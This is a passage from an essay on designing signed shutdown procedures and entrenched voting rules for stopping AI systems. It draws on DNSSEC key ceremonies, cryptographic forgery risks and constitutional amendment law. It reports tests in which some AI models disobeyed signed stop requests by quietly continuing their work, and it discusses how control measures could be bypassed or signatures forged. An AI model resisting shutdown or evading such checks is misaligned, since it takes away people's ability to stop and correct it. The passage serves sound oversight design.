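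The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). The scheme does its arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime number, for example 17, so each of the 17 possible secrets fits the holder's point with exactly one slope. All the slopes were equally likely, so the holder learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power. To require three holders instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

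The threshold involves the same tradeoff as a voting threshold. Suppose each of seven key holders has a 10 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a genuine shutdown order and a 10 per cent chance of being willing to sign a false one.

| Holders needed | Genuine order blocked | False order possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |

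These figures assume that the holders fail independently. In 2020 they did not.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that a faulty lock had shut them out of one of the safes. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling it open, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). On 15 February, IANA's Kim Davies announced that the safe was open and scheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC that night, a little over three days late (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures for the current quarter already existed and IANA had a complete second site in Virginia.

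Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling to either site. IANA turned to its disaster plan, a ceremony with only staff in the room. Staff would get access to three officers' credentials either by having the officers send their keys or by drilling open their deposit boxes. On an engineers' mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. IANA chose to have the keys posted, and four officers sent theirs in tamper-evident bags. They watched on YouTube as staff opened the boxes, and could raise objections in a private chat channel. IANA planned to generate nine months of signatures instead of three, in case nobody could travel for the rest of the year.

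### Nominal and real control

The plan to drill the boxes shows that the three-of-seven rule could be bypassed. The officers' cards never leave IANA's buildings, so staff with a drill and enough time could get at them without the officers. The officers, as outsiders, can make misuse hard to hide, but they probably can't prevent it.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives a method for finding such gaps. The method lists every group that could bring about an action, taking into account both ordinary approvals and powers to reset credentials, install updates or bypass a check. It counts keys controlled by one party as a single key, however many people carry them.

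Suppose any two of three officials must approve a shutdown order. On paper, the smallest groups that can issue one are the three pairs. But if one administrator, whom the rule doesn't mention, can reset all three officials' credentials, perhaps because people forget passwords, that administrator can log in as two of the officials in turn and issue the order alone.

Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, applied the method to one of the company's own protocols. Taking an action by the normal route required five independent parties, but a route that began by replacing a certificate required only three.

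With an AI system, the machine that checks the signature may be the easiest part to tamper with. If the operator can update that machine's software, it can replace the electoral commission's public key with its own, and every genuine order will fail the check. The public key should therefore be stored in hardware that the operator can't rewrite, and inspectors should test that hardware with a harmless signed message.

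Even so, someone must be able to replace a key that has leaked or grown old. IANA published a new root key in January 2025 and left it unused for 21 months so that computers could add it to the keys they trust. The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026, and the old one is due for revocation on 11 January 2027. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the change went to plan, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. A data centre that missed such a change would reject every later shutdown order, and its operators might not find out until someone tried to shut it down.

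### From the count to a signed order

If the electoral commission reports 52 per cent for a shutdown when the true figure was 48, the order the key holders sign will still be valid. Before signing, they should compare the commission's total with at least one independent count. They should have no say over whether the shutdown is wise, because a key holder allowed to refuse on the grounds that hospitals need the system would have a veto over the electorate.

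The order should name the system and its copies, the services to stop, and the time. It also needs a serial number. Without one, anyone who kept an old order could send it again after a lawful restart, and the signature would still be valid.

Key holders may refuse anyway. Under a three-of-seven rule, five refusals block the order, and a government that appointed all seven could probably arrange five. Bodies such as the courts, the opposition, the universities and a doctors' association could instead each appoint one. A legal duty to sign a certified result would help, as would trained deputies, of whom IANA keeps 12 in reserve.

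Coercion is harder to deal with. Publishing the holders' names, as IANA does, makes them accountable but also lets blackmailers identify them. The holders are somewhat safer if their keys work only in a witnessed room, since threatening one at home produces no signature. But then anyone who surrounds the building can stop the ceremony. Using two sites under different police forces would make that more difficult. Putting one of them abroad would make it more difficult still, though voters would have to accept an order signed in another country.

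The ceremony is also slow. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* gives 48 to 72 hours as the expected time between announcing an emergency ceremony and holding it. A three-day wait is tolerable after a vote that took weeks to organise, particularly if officials have already suspended the system. Holders who all live in one country could meet within hours.

### If no signature arrives

DNSSEC signatures expire. If nobody had held a ceremony in the spring of 2020, validation would have failed from July, according to Domain Incite (2020), and people whose networks check signatures might have lost access to signed sites. Validation therefore stops working unless the root's signatures are renewed, just as a chip that needs a keep-alive signal stops working without one.

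An AI system could run until it receives a signed stop order, or run only while it has a signed permission to continue. Under the first rule, people who want to keep it running can prevent a shutdown by blocking the message, locking the building or losing the keys. Under the second, people who want to stop it can use the same methods, and an accident such as a jammed safe could close hospitals that depend on it.

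The root's signatures are made before the old ones expire, so a three-day delay in February 2020 did no harm. For an AI system, a stock of permissions signed in advance would undermine a vote to shut it down. If the key holders signed nine months of permissions in April and the electors voted for a shutdown in May, the operator could keep running the system until the new year. In 2020 IANA planned to lock the extra signatures away and release them only as needed. The same arrangement would work for an AI system's permissions, but whoever guarded them would then decide whether the system ran, whatever the seven key holders thought.

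A system that could do great harm should probably stop when a required signature is missing, provided that a standby can take over its services and that each signed permission lasts long enough to cover an unexpected delay. A week would have covered the delay caused by the broken lock in El Segundo. The electorate would also need a signed stop order that takes effect at once, since a week is a long time if the system is cutting off power. A low-risk system, such as a parking chatbot, could run until it receives a stop order.

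### Whether the system has stopped

In the ShutdownMod tests described earlier, AI models usually, but not always, obeyed stop requests whose signatures they could check. Biyani and colleagues also found that some models doubted a request but did not check its signature. On the standard programming tasks, models that disobeyed usually kept working without announcing a refusal, so an overseer who looked only for stated refusals would have missed most of them. Signatures are worth having, but a power switch or a chip outside the model's control should act on them.

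Actions a model has already scheduled may still go ahead after it is switched off. The grid system might already have queued an instruction to disconnect a third district tomorrow morning, and the substation will carry it out whether or not the system is running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that a job an agent has handed to another computer can go ahead even after the agent's process has ended and its password has expired. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the agent's authority centrally stopped an action it had already scheduled. The action failed only when the computer due to perform it had also received an instruction to reject anything under the old authority.

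Their protocol has three possible results: stopped, not stopped or unknown. A computer that doesn't reply counts as unknown, however long the wait. A shutdown procedure should do the same, and require a signed receipt from every substation and hospital that took instructions from the system. The commission should not announce that the system is off until every receipt has arrived.

### When the system can break the lock

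On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working separately, had found flaws in some of the cryptography now used online through tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so no software patch removes them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in current use.

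Nothing in the statement suggests that anyone can forge the root key's signatures, but forgery is a concern for any shutdown order that relies on a signature. Secret sharing protects the pieces of a key from any attacker, whereas anyone who can solve the mathematical problem behind a signature can forge it. In the toy example, someone who can factor 33 doesn't need the key holders, the safes or the cards. In Wu and colleagues' terms, a system that can factor the real key's number is a group of one that can issue any order.

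Newer mathematics may not hold either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is very easy to verify by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovers keys and signs messages of the tester's choice. Secret use of the attack would be much harder to notice, because a forgery made with a recovered key passes the same check as a genuine signature.

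A system that needs permission to keep running could forge its own renewals indefinitely, while one that runs until it receives a stop order would gain nothing by forging that order. As a precaution, every permission could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. A stop order could take effect with either signature alone. That would make stop orders easier to forge, but this seems the better risk if a standby is ready.

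The key holders also need to be able to change signing algorithms quickly, and the root shows how slow this can be. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would move the root key from RSA to an elliptic-curve algorithm, but neither is quantum-resistant. In November, engineers were still comparing quantum-resistant options for DNS, according to CircleID's *IETF 127*.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before the public, and they sensibly kept the details secret, since publishing them would have helped attackers. But an AI company facing a shutdown vote could also know of a flaw in the signature on the order while the key holders did not. The law could require the company to tell them at once. Publicity might also help the company, because once people know that signatures can fail, an operator who doesn't want to stop can call a genuine order a forgery.

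The night engineer should therefore have evidence that doesn't depend on cryptography. If the key holders sign on live television, read out the order's serial number and send a paper copy with two officials the engineer has met, a forger has to fake all of that too. The engineer also needs a breaker that can be operated by hand.

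## Bloomington's 95 per cent clause and the practice of constitutional amendment

A government or company that expects to lose a shutdown vote may find it easier to change the rules than to win. It could double the number of signatures a petition needs, or take the signing keys away from their holders. Entrenchment, which makes rules harder to change, guards against this but also preserves any mistakes in them. In October 2026 Dave Rollo, a city councillor in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed an extreme version, a ban on artificial superintelligence that could be reversed only if more than 95 per cent of the city's registered voters voted to reverse it.

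### The Bloomington ordinance

Bloomington has about 80,000 people and a large state university. Rollo first proposed a moratorium on general AI in 2023 but withdrew it after an hour's debate, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. In June 2026 the council passed a similar resolution by nine votes to none. It called for a moratorium until somebody could guarantee that the technology "aligns with human values and well-being", according to the City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a resolution only urges others to act, whereas the October proposal was an ordinance, which is a local law.

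The ordinance would prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city limits. Rollo described superintelligence as an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually all cognitive fields and improves its own technology without continuous human supervision. No such system exists yet. The city could impose civil penalties or refer a violation to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The draft also had a sunset clause, which ends a law automatically. WBIW describes the measure as a temporary response to the lack of state and federal legislation.

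The council passed an amended version on 4 November by seven votes to none, with two members absent. Askins (2026) reports in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that some of the amendments narrowed its scope so that it would not affect ordinary users of AI. Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign it on 19 November. In a statement printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), Thomson asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them, and was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring people's private digital activity. Under Indiana law a mayor who does nothing for ten days has vetoed an ordinance, so the default favoured the status quo. An override takes six of the council's nine votes. The council could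 try for one from 2 December, but Rollo told Askins he hoped to agree on a new version with the mayor.

Even with the mayor's signature, the 95 per cent clause would probably not have bound a later council. American courts generally hold that a legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one enacted, a principle the Supreme Court endorsed for general legislation in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810. A later council could therefore repeal both the clause and the ban by ordinary ordinance. On paper, repeal would take tens of thousands of voters, but five councillors and a willing mayor might be enough. A rule can bind a council only if it is in a law the council cannot change, such as a state constitution.

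### Why 95 per cent of registered voters means never

If a court did enforce the clause in a city with 60,000 registered voters, repeal would need more than 57,000 votes. Turnout in American city elections held separately from national ones is often a quarter or less, which here would be at most 15,000 people. Even if they all voted for repeal, it would fall 42,000 votes short. Holding the vote during a presidential election would not help much, since fewer than seven in ten of Indiana's registered voters took part in 2020.

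The threshold would be hard to meet even in countries with much higher turnout. About 98 per cent of registered Chileans voted in 1988, and at that turnout repeal would need 97 per cent of the votes cast. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, turnout was 95 per cent in 1999, so practically everyone who voted would have had to support repeal.

In many places even that would not be enough, because some of the people on the roll have died or moved. The Pew Center on the States estimated in 2012 that about one in eight American voter registrations was invalid or significantly inaccurate. Some of those people could still vote, but if 5 per cent of the names on the roll belong to people who have died or moved away, the remaining residents cannot repeal the law even if they all vote to. A university town is likely to have more of these names than most places, because thousands of students arrive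 and leave every year.

The clause therefore lets 5 per cent of the roll block repeal by not voting. It is also lopsided, because seven councillors can adopt a ban that 57,000 voters could not repeal. Such a rule might suit a decision that everyone was sure would always be right, but nobody can be that sure about a technology that does not exist. This may be why the draft also had a sunset clause. If the ban expires anyway, the 95 per cent rule only prevents early repeal.

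### The American, German and Indian rules

National constitutions are easier to amend than the Bloomington draft, though some are still very hard to amend. Under Article V of the US constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can ask Congress to call a convention to propose one. Congress has never called such a convention. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of the 50, must then ratify the amendment, either through their legislatures or through special conventions.

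Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 proposed amendments since 1789. Congress has sent 33 to the states, and the states have ratified 27. The first stage therefore stops nearly everything, and what gets through it usually succeeds. No amendment has gone through both stages since 1971, when the states needed only about three months to ratify a voting age of 18. (The most recent addition, in 1992, was one that Congress had proposed in 1789.)

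Thirteen states can block an amendment, and the 13 smallest together have under 5 per cent of the population. In the worst case, Article V is therefore almost as demanding as Rollo's clause. But small states such as Wyoming and Vermont seldom agree, and when a state legislature does nothing, the question has at least been put to legislators, whose job is to decide it.

Article V originally barred amendments to two clauses until 1808. One prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before that year, which shows that entrenchment can protect a clause regardless of its merits. The other required any direct tax to be in proportion to the census. Article V also forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, and this protection has no end date.

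Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was written to guard against the opposite danger. The Weimar constitution had allowed two-thirds of parliament to change anything. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies arrested or in hiding, the Reichstag used that power to let Hitler's government make laws on its own. Article 79 of the Basic Law still allows amendment by two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. An amendment must also expressly change the text, so that parliament cannot override the constitution without saying so. The article's third paragraph, often called the eternity clause, rules out any amendment that affects human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states that share in making its laws. Outside this core, parliament has amended the Basic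 Law more than 60 times.

India's constitution contains no such clause. Most amendments need two-thirds of the members voting in each house of parliament and a majority of each house's total membership. Some also need the approval of half the state legislatures. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery, challenged a law that let the state of Kerala take the monastery's land. In 1973 the Supreme Court held, by seven to six, that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". The judges in the majority gave different lists of what this included, and later courts have added to them. Parliament has continued to pass amendments, and there have now been more than a hundred.

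### Whether difficult rules prevent change

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz tested whether constitutions with harder amendment rules change less often, using the constitutions of the American states and of some thirty countries. Lutz scored each amendment procedure by adding points for every hurdle, such as a second chamber, a supermajority or a referendum. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often, and longer ones more often, since they contain more details to correct. Lutz argued that when a constitution was very hard to amend and still lasted a long time, some other means of change had usually replaced formal amendment, above all reinterpretation by judges.

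Tom Ginsburg and James Melton came to a different conclusion in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They found that the published indices of difficulty agree poorly with each other, because scholars weigh the hurdles differently. A two-thirds rule is hard to meet in a parliament of six parties but easy where one party has 70 per cent of the seats. Formal difficulty was a poor predictor of how often a country amended its constitution. How often the country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor, and they took this as a sign of an "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about how readily people should amend a constitution.

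Amending Japan's constitution requires two-thirds of all members of each house and a majority in a referendum. That is harder than the German rule, but the difference is hardly enough to explain why Japan's constitution has not been amended since 1947.

The past rate of amendment is a crude measure of culture, because it might also reflect a country's party system or the quality of its legal drafting. The data also include no threshold close to 95 per cent of registered voters, and a rule that strict would surely matter. Within the range that real constitutions use, though, designers can probably infer less than they hope about how long a shutdown procedure would last from whether it requires three-fifths or two-thirds. People's habits matter at least as much. A procedure that voters have seen in use, even in a drill, may be safer than one with a higher threshold that everybody has forgotten.

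Rigid rules can also lead people to discard a whole document, including the parts that worked, because they cannot amend a rule they have come to dislike. Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions typically last about 19 years, and that more flexible ones tend to last longer.

### Amendment rules that leave themselves exposed

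A supermajority requirement gives little protection if a smaller majority can repeal it. In Hungary, a provision from the 1990s required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, so that no single party could write one alone. But two-thirds of parliament could amend that provision. In 2010 the Fidesz party won 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. It removed the four-fifths requirement that summer and passed its own constitution the next year.

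Richard Albert argued in *Amending Constitutional Amendment Rules* (2015) that no part of a constitution is more important than its amendment rules, yet relatively few democracies make these rules harder to amend than everything else. Canada does, since changing its amending formula requires the consent of the federal parliament and all ten provinces. South Africa usually amends its constitution with a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly, but changing its founding values or the clause that sets this higher threshold requires 75 per cent of the Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. Most German lawyers infer that nobody may repeal their constitution's eternity clause, though the clause does not list itself among the things it protects.

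Albert recommends protecting amendment rules partly by requiring any change to them to pass more than once over time. Sweden has long done something like this for its whole constitution, with two votes in parliament and a general election between them. A majority that expects to be in opposition afterwards has a reason to be careful, and voters can punish a party that tampers with the rules.

For an AI system, an exposed rule could be a minor one. If the law protects the simple-majority threshold for a shutdown but lets a minister decide by regulation what counts as a valid petition, an operator who wants to prevent a shutdown only has to persuade the minister.

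### When a threshold survives a vote on itself

A threshold can also fall because enough people would prefer another. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson modelled this in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). In their model, voters do not know exactly which future changes they will favour, but some expect to want change more often than others do. Those who expect to want it often prefer a low threshold. Barberà and Jackson call a threshold self-stable if it survives when people use it to vote on replacing it. Formally, a rule requiring $s$ votes is self-stable if, for every alternative $s'$,

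$$\text{number who prefer } s' \text{ to } s \;<\; s$$

Suppose 100 electors disagree about how many votes should be needed to stop an AI system. Residents who have lost power once might want 40 to be enough, while people whose pensions depend on the system might want 75. 25 electors favour 40 votes, 30 favour 51, 25 favour 60 and 20 favour 75. Each elector prefers thresholds closer to their favourite, and everybody votes.

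| Threshold in force | Want it lower | Want it higher | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 75 | No |
| 51 | 25 | 45 | Yes |
| 60 | 55 | 20 | Yes |
| 75 | 80 | 0 | No |
| 95 | 100 | 0 | No |

Electors replace a threshold of 40, because changing it takes 40 votes and 75 of them want to. At 60, 55 electors want a lower number, which is a majority but five votes short of changing the rule. A threshold of 95 is so unpopular that everybody would vote to replace it. Rollo's clause would have lasted in Bloomington only because most people do not vote.

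A threshold that lasts in quiet times may be voted out after an incident. If a blackout persuades 15 of the electors who favoured 60 to favour 40 instead, 70 electors will then want a threshold below 60, which is enough to overturn a rule of 60. A simple majority rule would survive, because only 40 electors would want a lower threshold and only 30 a higher one.

Barberà and Jackson also considered constitutions with two voting thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. A high threshold for changing the rules makes a rule durable whether or not it is a good one. In the original example, if 51 votes are enough to change the rules, a threshold of 60 for ordinary decisions does not last, because 55 people want it lower. If changing the rules takes 81 votes, every threshold from 40 to 75 lasts, including the two that most people think are wrong.

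Florida has tried something close to this. In 2006 its voters raised the threshold for state constitutional amendments from a simple majority to 60 per cent. The change passed with just under 58 per cent, so it would have failed under its own rule. An amendment protecting abortion rights failed in 2024 with about 57 per cent of the vote.

Ohio shows how tempting such a change is when people can predict the next vote. In August 2023 its legislature asked voters to raise the same threshold to 60 per cent, three months before they were due to vote on abortion rights. Voters rejected the change by 57 per cent to 43. In November the abortion amendment passed with about 57 per cent of the vote, which would have been too little under the higher threshold. An operator that expected to lose a shutdown vote by a similar margin would have just as much reason to ask for a 60 per cent threshold.

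### Binding the next generation

A common defence of entrenchment is that it is a form of precommitment, in which people limit their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. Jon Elster made the standard example famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

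The comparison suits AI systems better than it suits most constitutional subjects. A population may set its rules with clearer judgment before it depends on a persuasive system than after years of talking to one. The chatbot experiments give this some support, at least for open conversations just before a vote. Rollo's ban follows the same logic, since it would take effect before anyone had built a superintelligence.

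Elster later doubted the analogy. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he pointed out that Ulysses ties up himself, whereas people who write constitutions mostly tie up their opponents and people not yet born. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron added in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that Ulysses knows he will be wrong when he begs for release. Citizens who want to change a constitution may disagree with the people who wrote it, possibly for good reasons, and nobody has shown which side's judgment is impaired. If voters in 2046 want to lift a ban on superintelligence, an AI may have manipulated them, or they may have learned how to build superintelligence safely.

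Thomas Jefferson took this objection furthest. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind its successors. From mortality tables he calculated that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that. It was not enough, he thought, that later generations could repeal a law, because factions and bribery could prevent them from doing so. (By coincidence, 19 years is about how long constitutions have lasted in practice.)

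Madison replied that the dead also leave benefits, such as independence, and that people who inherit those benefits may fairly inherit some of the obligations. He also worried about the weeks before each expiry, when nobody would know which rules would apply. This second problem is severe for a shutdown procedure, because an operator could remove the switches during a month-long lapse.

Governments can consult each generation without letting the rules lapse. Fourteen American states automatically ask voters at fixed intervals, often every 20 years, whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. If voters say no, the existing constitution continues. A country could ask the same question about its shutdown procedure.

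Jefferson's objection applies much more strongly to entrenching a decision than to entrenching the right to make one. Rollo's clause would have prevented later residents from choosing superintelligence, whereas a protected right to hold a shutdown vote leaves them free to keep a system, stop it or replace it. Removing that right could restrict them far more than any clause. If one generation lets companies dismantle the manual controls and automate the power stations, the next may have no way to restore manual control, regardless of its laws.

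Even so, keeping the option open would burden later generations. They would have to maintain standby services, hand-operated breakers and trained operators, possibly for decades without an emergency. They might also come to think that some AI systems have interests, and that a standing power to switch them off by majority vote is unjust. Neither possibility seems likely enough to justify leaving the right unprotected today, but both are reasons not to make its protection permanent.

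### Who interprets an unamendable clause

Whoever decides whether an amendment violates an unamendable clause has the last word, and that is usually a court. Germany's Constitutional Court has been cautious, and has never struck down a constitutional amendment under the country's eternity clause. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without access to the courts. The three dissenters thought the amendment violated the core principles that the clause protects.

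India's Supreme Court has used its own doctrine more boldly. In 1975 it struck down part of an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election, while Indira Gandhi was fighting a ruling that her election was invalid. In 1980 it struck down another that declared parliament's amending power unlimited. Few people now think those amendments were good. In 2015, however, the court used the same doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians and outsiders a role in choosing judges, which senior judges had done themselves. The judges may have been right that this threatened their independence, but they were deciding a case about their own power.

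A government that cannot amend a clause may instead try to change who interprets it. The day after the Kesavananda judgment, Gandhi's government passed over the three most senior judges, all of whom had been in the majority, and made one of the dissenters chief justice.

Judges can also set aside unamendable text. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and barred any amendment to that limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber ruled that the ban on re-election did not apply, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017. The ruling went further than Bolivia's, which set aside a term limit that voters could have amended but had chosen to keep.

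In a shutdown case, the operator could ask a court to hold that the vote is unconstitutional, perhaps because switching off the hospital system would endanger patients' right to life. A judge might well agree, since the harm from switching the system off would be easier to prove than the harm from leaving it on. One precaution is to limit the court to checking whether officials followed the procedure, and to make it rule by a fixed date, after which the vote goes ahead. Another is to write the clause so plainly that ordinary people can see a breach without a court's help. "A vote takes place within 60 days of a confirmed incident" is easier to defend through public protest than a clause that protects "meaningful human control".

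### Protecting the vote, the stop and the restart

The right to hold a shutdown vote needs the strongest protection, because as long as that right survives, every other part of the procedure can be repaired. Hungary's four-fifths rule suggests protecting the amendment rule too, and Bloomington's difficulty suggests putting both in a law above the body they restrain. The protected text should be short, since Lutz found that people amend detailed constitutions more often. It should guarantee that a confirmed trigger leads to a vote, that the operator maintains the means to carry out the decision, and that a stopped system stays off until the procedure allows it to restart.

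A sensible way to abolish the right might be to hold two referendums at least four years apart, each requiring a majority of the votes and an approval quorum. A persuasive system could win one vote during a good year, but winning both would be harder, especially if the operator had to keep the manual controls working until after the second. If voters still wanted to give up the right, probably no one would have the standing to refuse them.

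No law stands above all the countries where a worldwide system operates. Governments could write the right into a treaty, but treaties usually let members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A government could similarly leave a shutdown treaty when its own company's system came up for a vote. A notice period of several years would help if the other members could hold the vote before the withdrawal took effect.

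The threshold for stopping should be easier to change than the right to vote, because nobody yet knows the best number. MakerDAO's voters tripled theirs between 2019 and 2022 as they learned more about how somebody might attack it. The main risk is that people will change the threshold with a particular vote in mind, as Ohio's legislature tried to do. The Venice Commission recommends not changing the basic rules of a referendum in the year before it. The same delay could apply here, so that a new threshold never governs a vote people already expect.

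The procedure could also require a proposal to raise the threshold to pass at the new threshold. Florida's 60 per cent rule would have failed this test. In the example with 100 electors, suppose any change needs 51 votes and an increase also needs as many votes as the new threshold. The 55 electors who want less than 60 can then bring it down to 51, but the 45 who want more than 51 cannot raise it, so only a simple majority lasts. A country with good reason to want a two-thirds rule would therefore find it hard to adopt one.

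It is tempting to make restarting harder than stopping, since a wrongful restart may do damage that nobody can undo. But the size of that damage is already part of the decision to stop. Using the earlier symbols, let $p$ be the probability that the system is dangerous, $F$ the cost of keeping a safe system off and $M$ the cost of running a dangerous one. Let $C$ be the cost of changing over, in either direction. Then it is worth stopping a running system if

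$$p > \frac{F + C}{F + M}$$

and worth restarting a stopped one if

$$p < \frac{F - C}{F + M}$$

With $F = 10$, $M = 190$ and $C = 2$, people should stop the system if the chance of danger is above 6 per cent and restart it if the chance is below 4 per cent. In between, they should leave it as it is. The changeover cost makes both decisions slightly harder to justify, and by the same amount, so it gives no reason to require more votes for a restart than for a stop.

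Stop and restart votes differ in the evidence available. While a system is stopped, engineers can look for the fault and may learn more each month, whereas a running system may cause the disaster before they find it. The operator also has a reason to keep asking for a restart, and as with repeated recalls, every extra vote is another chance of a wrong result. A restart vote should therefore need the same majority as a stop but meet conditions beforehand. Independent engineers might have to publish what went wrong and what has changed, as the American aviation regulator did before the 737 MAX flew again. If a restart vote failed, the rules could bar another until the engineers reported a further change.

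These technical conditions belong in ordinary law or regulations, because engineers will need to revise them as systems change, but the protected text should include the duty to meet them. Otherwise a minister friendly to the operator could keep the restart vote and reduce the conditions to a form that the operator fills in.
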